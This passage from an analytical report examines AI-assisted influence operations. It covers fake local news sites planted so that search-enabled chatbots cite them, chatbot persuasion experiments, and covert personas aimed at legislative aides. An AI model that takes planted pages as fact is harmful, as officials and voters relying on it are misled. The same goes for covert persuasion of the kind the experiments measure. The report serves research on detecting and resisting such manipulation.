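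In North Carolina, CiviClick's emails supported a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to people they took for constituents, but those people hadn't sent the messages and knew nothing about them. The replies exposed the forgery, whereas Kreps and Kriner's experiment counted a reply as a success for the letter. Replying works as a check when a forger uses a real person's name and contact details, but it would be less effective against an invented constituent, because the operator could answer as that person.

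### AI in congressional offices

An office that receives more mail than it can read has reason to let software sort and summarise it, and congressional staff now use chatbots for this and many other tasks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post investigation from 2026, draws on internal rules and interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. They described using chatbots to prepare questions for hearings, draft amendments and write speeches. One subcommittee had asked AI to suggest witnesses. While working on a housing bill, Mike Flood, a Republican congressman, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up houses.

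Officials used to rely on aides, experts and lobbyists for some of this work, such as choosing which facts go into a briefing or which experts to invite. When a chatbot makes those choices, anyone who can influence its answers might influence the official without talking to anybody in the office.

The House bars staff from entering constituents' personal information into chatbots and from letting AI finalise legislation. Staff can still use a chatbot to draft a reply to a constituent. The ban on entering personal information protects privacy, but it also prevents staff from using the chatbot to help check whether the constituent exists. Most of the staff interviewed said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had punished someone for breaking them.

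It is hard to say how common this is. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and roughly half are in use. These figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude instead, and don't show whether licence holders ask for policy advice or just correct their spelling. The interviews give more detail, but the two dozen people who agreed to talk to a newspaper may not be typical.

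In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record and the text of every bill from the last two Congresses through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classed about 3% of floor speeches as largely AI-written, compared with 26% of "extensions of remarks", the written statements that members add to the record, often to congratulate somebody. Decker found no effect of AI use on the political content of substantive bills or on how many bills members introduced.

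AI-written remarks were more socially progressive than others, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. Decker suspects the difference comes from the models' writing style and the kinds of text staff give them. He withdrew a finding that aides keep their AI habits when they change offices, after discovering a mistake in his analysis.

Decker's results offer some reassurance that chatbots are not quietly rewriting legislation, but a detector can only check text that an office publishes. If an aide reads a chatbot's summary of a bill and explains it to her boss in her own words, Pangram cannot detect the chatbot's influence, even if the summary was wrong.

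State legislators may depend on chatbots more. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator, has no full-time staff and uses AI for policy research, speeches, constituent email and writing legislation. She has fewer people to catch an error, and many state legislatures have no rules on AI.

### How a planted page gets into an answer

People can influence a chatbot's answer without hacking it, by publishing false web pages. When someone asks about a recent or local matter, the chatbot often searches the web and its language model writes an answer based on a few of the pages it finds. The answer depends heavily on those pages if the model learned little about the subject in training. A false page about a county official is more likely to be used than one about a famous senator, because there may be almost no other pages about the official and there are thousands about the senator.

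Publishing pages for AI tools to find through search is faster than contaminating training text, which the Pravda network apparently tries to do. Contaminated text can only affect models trained later, whereas a search can pick up a new page as soon as a search engine lists it.

Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reported for CyberScoop on 15 October that the Israeli security firm VisionHeight had found a network of fake local news sites covering races in at least 14 US states. The sites cited one another and published hundreds of slightly different statements that a given candidate was the stronger choice on some issue. Few people would want to read these statements, but the sites were open to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity, an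 AI search service, had cited one of the sites as its first source for an answer.

A single citation is weak evidence, but a larger test followed two weeks later. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT was citing the sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) gives the details. NPR put 37 questions to each service on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers and Google's Gemini in none, though Gemini declined to answer seven times. The operator had set up all the sites on 15 September, so it took little more than five weeks for them to be cited in about half of ChatGPT's answers to NPR's questions.

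ChatGPT did worst on candidates who probably had the least other coverage. When asked about five candidates for Michigan city councils, it cited the network every time. In a congressional race, it said one candidate had the most detailed plan on affordability and linked to a supposed local newspaper whose 16 stories were all about him. After OpenAI responded to NPR's findings, NPR asked about the race five more times. ChatGPT cited that newspaper in every answer, but only some still called his plan the most detailed.

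NPR wrote its questions with the network in mind, so the result doesn't mean that half of all election answers drew on fake newspapers. NPR also asked most of its questions only once, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time. Most of the sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as voting records, so they weren't necessarily spreading falsehoods. But the sites were still false fronts, because they hid their sponsor and posed as newsrooms. NPR couldn't find out who runs them. One of the promoted candidates and the Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement.

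Foreign propaganda has entered chatbots' answers in a similar way. In July 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false stories from a Russian network of fake American newspapers. The chatbots repeated the stories 31.75% of the time, according to Lawfare. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* traces the network to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow. The audit used 570 prompts about 19 false stories, so it measured how chatbots handled subjects with a known falsehood attached. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the percentage is a poor guide to how current chatbots would do.

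### From a chatbot's answer to an official's decision

These tests show that planted pages can appear in a chatbot's answers, but none involved an official. To affect a decision, a planted claim would have to appear in the answer to an aide's question. The aide would then have to believe it, and it would have to matter to her boss's decision.

Before a town hall in a city she didn't know well, the press secretary to Cleo Fields, a Democratic congressman, asked Claude for the names of local newspapers and television stations. Such a list could include a fake local newspaper, but she then phoned each outlet, and a newspaper with no staff probably wouldn't have answered. An aide who pastes an AI summary of local opinion into a memo makes no such check.

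In summer 2026, the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, submitted an amendment summary that still contained the words "Claude responded". No reports indicate that anything in it was false or planted, but the case suggests that text can go from a chatbot into an official document without anyone reading the first line.

### What would settle the question

The simplest improvement would be to verify a random sample of commenters. The air district would need answers from about 380 people to estimate the share of forged comments among 20,000 to within five percentage points. At the 3% reply rate it got, it would have to contact some 13,000 people, and those who replied might still be unrepresentative. It would do better to choose 400 names at random and keep trying by phone and post until nearly all of them had answered. This would show roughly how many comments were forged,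 though not whether they changed any votes.

To find that out, researchers would need offices that agree in advance to take part. For example, legislators could consent to receive invented letters at some point during a year, without knowing when. Researchers would randomly choose which offices received a batch about a minor bill, compare what aides in each group told their bosses about local opinion, and reveal the fakes before anyone voted. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, an earlier field experiment, looked at votes themselves, but letting a fake letter affect a real law would be hard to justify. An aide's written recommendation is probably the closest acceptable substitute for a vote.

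A similar test could cover chatbots. Aides would write a briefing using a chatbot that searches a closed copy of the web. For half of the aides, that copy would include a planted page containing a false claim. If the claim turned up in 5% of briefings written without the page and 15% of those written with it, researchers would need about 140 aides in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could recruit that many across many legislatures.

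Some offices would probably agree to receive fake letters as part of a study. Neblo (2025), in testimony to Congress, drew on nineteen years of field experiments with "Deliberative Town Halls", which suggests that long-running research on how representatives and constituents communicate is practical. But offices that volunteered would probably be more careful than most, so the results might understate how easily an ordinary office could be misled.

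## How far AI conversation changes minds

An operator who gets a message to an aide still has to change what the aide thinks or does. Several large experiments have tested how well chatbots do this, mostly with paid participants from the general public. They leave little doubt that a chatbot can shift opinions in a short conversation, but they are a much weaker guide to how well it would persuade a tax lobbyist.

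### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is based on nearly 77,000 responses collected in the UK, from more than 42,000 people according to Simon. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The statements covered more than 700 issues. The researchers told each model which side to argue and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

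On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. This suggests that an operator can persuade people considerably more by getting them to reply. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to see what made the difference.

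| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Extra training for persuasion, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

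The extra training made a small open-source model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. An operator may therefore not need a leading company's model, so that company's safeguards may not stop him.

Facts worked better than psychological techniques. Models that appealed to listeners' moral values or tried to draw out their experiences did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. It isn't clear why. A long list of claims may be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener, or it may just make the case look strong.

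Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to supply many facts will eventually run out of good ones.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. On most policy questions there are enough true facts to argue either side.

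Conspiracy theories are different because there is less true evidence for them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of their earlier paper, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, but they were much less able to raise it when told to give only accurate information. An operator with an invented story about a factory closure would probably have the same difficulty if his model stuck to the truth, but one who only wanted to present half of a real argument would not.

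### Voters in three countries

People's opinions of well-known politicians seem harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for a leading candidate before national elections. The participants included 2,306 Americans (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), as well as 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles (Science News). The Americans rated their support for the candidates out of 100 before and after a conversation of about six minutes.

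In Canada and Poland, a chatbot moved people about 10 points towards the candidate they liked less by arguing for that candidate. The effect was under 4 points in the United States, though sources disagree about which side moved more. *Studies* (The Star, 2025) and *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) report that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris. Science News instead reports that Harris supporters moved almost 4 points and Trump supporters about 2.3. Perhaps Americans moved less because they had already spent years making up their minds about Trump.

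Rand said that about one person in ten in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention, as did one in 25 in the United States, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

*Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) notes that the chatbots were less persuasive when researchers told them to avoid factual claims, but that the accuracy of their claims did not predict how persuasive they were. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so these results don't show how people would respond to a chatbot that hid its purpose.

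### AI against debaters and canvassers

An operator who wants to persuade 20 people could hire a skilled person instead of using AI, so it also matters how the two compare. Tadepalli describes a 2025 review of seven studies in which AI was about as persuasive as humans on average, though the results varied widely.

Newer models in live conversation are more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports an experiment in which people discussed one of ten UK policies by text for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

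| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

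The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This limits what a covert persona can do in live chat, because a supposed policy analyst who produces 300 words in a second will look like a machine. At a believable pace, the persona should be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. That is still a lot of skill for very little money, but it isn't superhuman. Email may restore some of the AI's advantage, since a long message that arrives an hour later looks normal, but the researchers tested only live chat.

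Most of the effect wore off. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. This fading is a serious weakness for a campaign that talks to voters in spring about an autumn election, but less of a problem for an operator who needs an aide to write a favourable memo this week.

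### From agreeing to acting

Moving a slider on a survey doesn't commit people to anything, so in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people would sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. They recruited 14,779 adults in the UK and told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade the participants. Anyone who wanted to sign had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

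A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. People also gave slightly more money to the organisations behind the petitions.

A separate test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, while talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7p. Linch doubts that the result applies to real fundraising, because the sums were so small. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

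Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a method changed opinions and how much it increased petition signing. In their second petition experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. But they could compare only 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

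The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who did. For officials, this difference may matter more than the averages. Like a lobbyist, a covert operator could concentrate on offices that already agree with him. He wouldn't have to change anyone's mind if a sympathetic aide put his amendment in front of her boss before a deadline. However, signing a petition involves almost no effort or risk, while an aide who pushes a bad amendment risks her reputation.

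### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The experiments so far used short conversations that people had agreed to. Barnes expected AI to have more influence through long relationships, and a recent field experiment gives some evidence against this.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

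Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's opinions differ to begin with). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

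This is good evidence that a slanted assistant won't subtly change the views of people who use it for everyday tasks. It is weaker evidence about a companion someone is emotionally attached to, or about a fake policy analyst. Kalla's chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, but a fake analyst writing to an aide can raise a bill himself and argue openly for his side, hiding only who he is and who sent him. If the aide is willing to discuss the bill, the open conversation may be the better comparison.

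### What a profile is good for

The files that GoLaxy and the Emirati operator compiled on lawmakers might seem a waste of effort if information about a person adds only 0.4 points. Olejnik concludes from the experiments that AI's influence will come more from the volume of plausible claims it can produce than from psychological profiling.

Once a conversation has started, knowing a person's views in advance may add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, because even a chatbot with no profile learns about her from what she types. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models participants' opinions, their reasons for them, and the sort of facts a pollster collects. They didn't test the closer knowledge of a person's worries and friends that a covert operator might have.

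They also couldn't test whether a profile helps to start a conversation, because all the participants had already agreed to have one. Suppose an operator writes to 1,000 aides, 2% of them reply, and each conversation moves an aide 10 points. His 20 conversations produce 200 points of opinion change. If profiles only improve his arguments, adding 0.4 points per conversation, the total rises to 208. If they also triple the reply rate, by showing him what each aide would want to discuss and with whom, he gets 60 conversations and 624 points.

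These numbers are invented, but they show why an operator might want a profile even if it barely improves his arguments. Some known cases fit this explanation. The fake Hong Kong consultancy tailored its job offers, not an argument about policy, and the operator in Syria used profiles to choose whom to approach. But nobody knows whether untailored messages would have done worse, so these cases don't prove that profiling improves access.

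### Why aides and lobbyists may respond differently

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI can persuade legislators, their staff, lobbyists or other experts. Kreps and Kriner's experiment with state legislators measured replies to single letters, not whether the legislators changed their minds. Applying the other results to officials therefore takes some guesswork.

Knowing more about an issue seems to help people resist AI persuasion a little. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. These figures compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far knowledgeable people moved overall. And a survey participant who knows more than most about immigration policy still knows far less than an aide who has worked on it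 for ten years.

An expert would also be more likely to check the AI's claims. The survey participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods, and whether they felt the AI had made things up had almost no relationship to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. In the combinations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to persuade most, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate. A lobbyist who looked up three of those claims at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one inaccurate claim, and might then distrust the rest. A careful operator could reduce this risk by using only true claims, apparently without losing much persuasive power on ordinary policy questions.

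Experts don't have firm opinions about everything, though. The American voters may have shifted less because they already had settled views of the candidates. If so, an aide with no firm opinion on a clause about licensing dental hygienists might be easier to persuade than the average participant was on a familiar national issue.

A person's professional interests can make them harder or easier to manipulate. A lobbyist for a hospital chain may privately accept an argument against her client but keep making the client's case because that is her job. But if an AI persona gives her a false figure that helps the client, she may pass it on without needing to be persuaded. The experiments don't measure that risk, since they looked only at whether people changed their own opinions or actions.

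Real policy debates also have opponents, while the conversations in these experiments included no advocate for the other side. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the increase in conspiracy belief that their chatbots had caused, so an opponent who answers a false claim might undo much of the damage. But opponents can only answer claims they hear about, and they are unlikely to hear about one made in a private email to an aide.

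Warnings may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings that people can instruct a chatbot to persuade or manipulate, including one that told participants which view the chatbot would push them toward. But an aide who thinks she is writing to a human analyst has no reason to apply such a warning.

### An experiment with people who know the subject

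In a better test, aides, lobbyists and think-tank researchers would correspond by email for six months about a technical policy they understand. They would agree in advance that some correspondents might be AI or might hide their purpose, but they wouldn't know which. The experimenters would randomly assign each participant an AI advocate, a human specialist arguing the same side as the AI, or a neutral correspondent who only sent news. Half of each group would also hear from an advocate for the other side.

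At the end, every participant would write a recommendation as if for a real legislator. Judges who didn't know which group each participant was in would score it from 0, firmly against the policy, to 100, firmly in favour. Researchers would then reveal the identities and purpose behind the messages, and ask for a second recommendation to see how much of any effect survived. They should also record how many participants stopped replying, since an AI that persuades only the few who keep writing is less useful to an operator.

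If the scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, about 100 people in each of the six groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the AI and the neutral correspondent. Detecting that an opposing advocate had eliminated an effect of that size would require about 200 per group, or 1,200 in all. Congress alone probably couldn't supply that many volunteers, but state legislatures, lobbying firms and think tanks might.

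If the AI still changed the recommendations of people who heard from both sides, it would be hard to defend the claim that expertise and rival advocates protect officials. If it changed only the recommendations of people who heard from one side, that would suggest rival advocates protect officials but expertise alone does not.

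## How far mass campaigns reach real audiences

The persuasion experiments used people who had agreed to take part. A campaign aimed at the general public has to reach people before it can persuade them, and most of the AI-assisted campaigns that investigators have exposed seem to have reached hardly anyone.

A campaign's output, its reach among real people and its effect on them are separate questions. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion. DiResta, who used to analyse covert campaigns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes more bluntly in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact."

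The usual example of a mass campaign is the one run by the Internet Research Agency. At its height, the agency's 400 staff published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. Researchers still disagree about the campaign's effect.

### A tenth of a point

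If 1% of a city's million adults, or 10,000 people, talk with a campaign's personas and each person's opinion moves 10 points on a 100-point scale, the city's average moves by (10,000 × 10) / 1,000,000, or 0.1 points. Chatbots have moved people by about 10 points in experiments, so the average shifts little here because the campaign reaches so few people. If it reached 10% of the city with the same conversation, the average would move by 1 point.

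A small average shift in opinion can still matter if the people who account for it live close together. If all 10,000 lived in one council district of 40,000 adults, opinion there would move by 2.5 points. A small shift can also matter if a few of those people act. If one in 100 wrote to a regulator, the regulator would receive 100 letters, whereas most items on the Southern California air board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

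Mass campaigns can probably influence people more easily on obscure subjects. CREST's *Disinformation*, a review of what researchers learned from the 2024 elections, finds that direct exposure to influence operations in the United States is tiny, but that small, short-term effects are possible on less prominent issues.

### Campaigns that found almost no audience

In October 2022 Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 (84%) got no likes. DiResta, who worked on the analysis, says Americans' own posts overwhelmingly dominated the conversations the networks tried to enter. One Iranian network did get some attention on Reddit by endorsing left-wing candidates in minor races.

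Those networks operated before ChatGPT came out, but AI doesn't seem to have helped their successors much. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, reviewed nine operations for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. AI had made the operations faster and larger, but the material was still poor and few real people engaged with it. One network disguised articles from Chinese state television as independent news but left the broadcaster's logo on some of the pictures. Models have improved since then, so operators should make fewer such mistakes now, but better writing alone doesn't bring readers.

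One set of about 30 pro-China YouTube channels had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but some of its videos had no comments, and fake accounts probably wrote many of the comments on others. Some of the views may also have been fake. In a separate case, according to Anthropic, the operators of the Malaysian manipulation platform wanted a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

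The French advertising agency in Anthropic's report produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for its roughly 70 invented news sites. It had Claude rewrite the same story in opposite political directions for different readers, and used more than 250 fake accounts to comment on the results. Most articles got little visible response, and many early followers of the sites' X accounts were fake. Anthropic rated the network Category Two because its articles hadn't spread beyond its own sites and accounts. However, Anthropic also cut off the network's access to Claude before the sites had much time to attract readers.

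OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another campaign, which tried to join an existing American debate. Its operators, probably at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments, posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity bills. They posted comments and AI-made images alongside links to real news stories. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts.

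OpenAI's report gives a related campaign about tariffs a rating of One. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the two campaigns ratings of One and Two, so the data-centre campaign presumably got the Two, which would fit the appearance of its comments on several platforms. OpenAI wants to build data centres and would benefit if people thought China was behind the opposition to them. Its conclusion that the campaign had little audience goes against that interest, which makes the conclusion easier to believe.

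X later announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. Only about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, and Linvill, the Clemson researcher, found that those 200 had essentially no audience. DiResta says politicians were already claiming that 200,000 Chinese accounts were manufacturing opposition to data centres, which overstates the number by a factor of about 1,000.

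### Campaigns that borrowed an audience

Operators reach more people when they use outlets that already have an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, according to the research project All Eyes on Wagner. The operator also offered places on a Russian training course for journalists in return for airtime on the national broadcaster, where listeners would take the material for ordinary local programming.

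Anthropic rated this operation Category Four because its material aired daily on FM radio and local news outlets carried it. The operator also prepared texts for the president's spokesperson, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the spokesperson used them.

Claude reduced the operator's work, but the operator reached its audience through the radio station. Anthropic gives no listening figures and no evidence that the broadcasts changed anyone's mind, though they may have. CREST notes that researchers have hardly studied influence operations in conflict settings. Findings about American Twitter users may not apply to people who get their news from a few radio stations during a civil conflict.

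DC Weekly, a Russia-linked website that posed as an American news outlet, gives clearer evidence of what AI adds. Until September 2023, its operators filled it with articles copied from partisan American sites and Russian state media. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after the change, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

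After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch, and it covered a wider range of topics. The researchers showed articles about the war in Ukraine to 880 American adults. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

The operators may have made other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff, so AI may not account for all of the extra output. The study also doesn't show that more people read the site. DC Weekly's best-known success was helping to spread a false story that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. Wack and colleagues think the site's other articles served mostly to make it look like a real news outlet when it published such a story.

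### Changing the subject

The yacht story came from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that has been unusually good at getting attention. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, tracked 11 of its false stories about extravagant purchases by Zelenskyy or his wife. Before these stories, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy together with words like "Bugatti" or "Cartier", so the researchers could follow each story by counting posts that contained his name and the relevant word.

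| Share of activity about Zelenskyy | Four weeks before | Week of release | Following week |
|---|---|---|---|
| X posts with words from the false story | Under 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| X posts implying that he is corrupt | 10.2% | 17.0% | 9.6% |
| Google searches with words from the false story | 0.1% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

X users wrote about 75,000 posts a day about Zelenskyy, so 7.6% of an average week's posts would be roughly 40,000. Interest faded quickly, but the campaign kept releasing new stories. Over the study's 18 months, the 11 stories raised the share of posts that implied corruption by about a tenth.

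Some of those posts may have come from fake accounts. However, the results held when the researchers removed the accounts with the fewest followers, and the rise in searches suggests real people were curious. Fact-checkers answered nearly every story, often within days, but posts accusing Zelenskyy of corruption outnumbered posts debunking such claims by more than 27 to one.

AI probably wasn't the main reason for this success. Storm-1516 paid influencers who already had large followings, and a French government investigation of 77 of its stories found no widespread use of bots. An operator with the money to pay influencers could have done much the same without a language model.

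The study didn't measure whether anyone believed the stories. In an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill argues that the campaign may not need to be believed, because policymakers can mistake what people are talking about for what people think. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research finding that legislators on Twitter were more likely to follow the public's choice of topics than to lead it, and responded most to their own supporters. If that is right, a mass campaign could mislead an official about her voters without changing their opinions.

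The stories appear to have reached at least one politician. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, linked to the yacht story while arguing against money for Ukraine. But she had long opposed that money, so the story probably gave her another argument without changing her position.

### A simulated campaign

Researchers can't ethically test a covert campaign on a real country, so some have simulated campaigns instead. *IO Factory* describes a social network of 10,000 simulated civilians, each controlled by a language model. The researchers ran it with and without 1,000 campaign accounts and repeated each comparison 13 times. One campaign promoted trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another tried to lower trust in public institutions.

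On a scale from 0 to 10, the first campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 points each, and the second lowered trust in institutions by 0.34 points. These figures exclude any shifts that happened without the campaign accounts.

These results provide little evidence about real people, and *IO Factory* itself warns that they don't estimate real-world persuasion. A language model judged how persuasive each post was, and a formula chosen by the researchers turned those judgements into changes of opinion. About half of the civilians also had direct contact with a campaign account, a far larger share than most exposed campaigns seem to reach.

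A simulation is more useful for testing how a result depends on its assumptions. Researchers can change which posts people see, keep everything else the same, and trace each shift in opinion to the posts that caused it. They could also use simulated campaigns to practise detecting coordination, since they know which accounts belong to the operator.

In the simulation, support for eating insects rose as much as trust in Russia, but the civilians' own posts were about three times as likely to be about Russia as about eating insects. The simulation can't establish whether real people behave in a similar way, but if they do, the number of posts about a subject would be a poor guide to how far opinions had moved.

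### Campaigns nobody catches

Nearly all the evidence about real campaigns comes from detected operations, which may not be typical. AI companies often find an operation while its staff are still writing the material. Anthropic says it disrupted several before they could build an audience, so their reach was low partly because they were caught early.

Careful operators can also avoid these companies. OpenAI says China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese models that operators run on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor them. King's College London's *AI propaganda factories* argues that serious operators are therefore unlikely to be easily captured in company threat reports.

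The resulting bias could be large. Suppose there are 90 crude campaigns and 10 skilled ones. If investigators catch half of the crude campaigns but only one in 20 of the skilled ones, they will find 45 crude campaigns and, on average, half a skilled one. Skilled campaigns would make up about 1% of the known cases, although they were 10% of the total. Companies also introduce some bias in the other direction, because they tend to publish their most striking cases and leave out many dull failures.

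Likes and shares also leave out people reached through private messages or radio. Like the Breakout Scale, they can miss influence on a single adviser.

View counts also leave out people who get a false claim from a chatbot. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which it links to Russia. Someone who asked one of those tools about Talarico could have come across the accusation without adding to the video's view count.

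### What platforms would have to release

Social media companies hold most of the missing information. X has not explained what the other 199,800 or so accounts in the Chinese network on its platform were doing, or how many people saw posts from the 200 that wrote about AI and energy. It could give outside researchers the posts, as Twitter did in 2022, with the number of real accounts that saw each one and a count of private conversations. AI companies could report how much of the material they saw being produced, so researchers could work out what share of it anyone read.

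Researchers would also need to know who saw the posts. In the city of a million, a survey of the whole population would have to detect a shift of 0.1 points. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting that shift would require about 980,000 people in each of two groups, nearly the whole population of two such cities. A survey that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence that the campaign had none. Detecting the 10-point shift among the people who had the conversations would take only about 100 people in each group.

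Those people might already differ from their neighbours, because partisans are more likely to seek out partisan material. A fairer comparison would be with users who followed the same accounts but happened not to log in during the campaign. Researchers could survey both groups a week later and six months later.

Researchers could also test Linvill's idea by polling constituents before and after a burst of fabricated posts, and asking legislative aides at the same times what they believe those constituents think. If the aides' estimates changed and the poll results did not, the campaign would have misled the officials without persuading the public.

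## Effects on polarisation and trust

A campaign that changes few votes could still leave people angrier with each other or less willing to believe the news. People often use "polarisation" for three different effects. Opinions can move apart, leaving fewer people in the middle. Hostility between political camps can grow, even if neither changes its views. People can also lose trust in the news, in institutions or in one another.

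Disagreement, personal hostility and distrust of the news don't have to grow together. Two neighbours who disagree mildly about gas heating can come to despise each other without either changing position, or they can stay friends while both stop believing the local newspaper.

### Why a government might prefer a divided public

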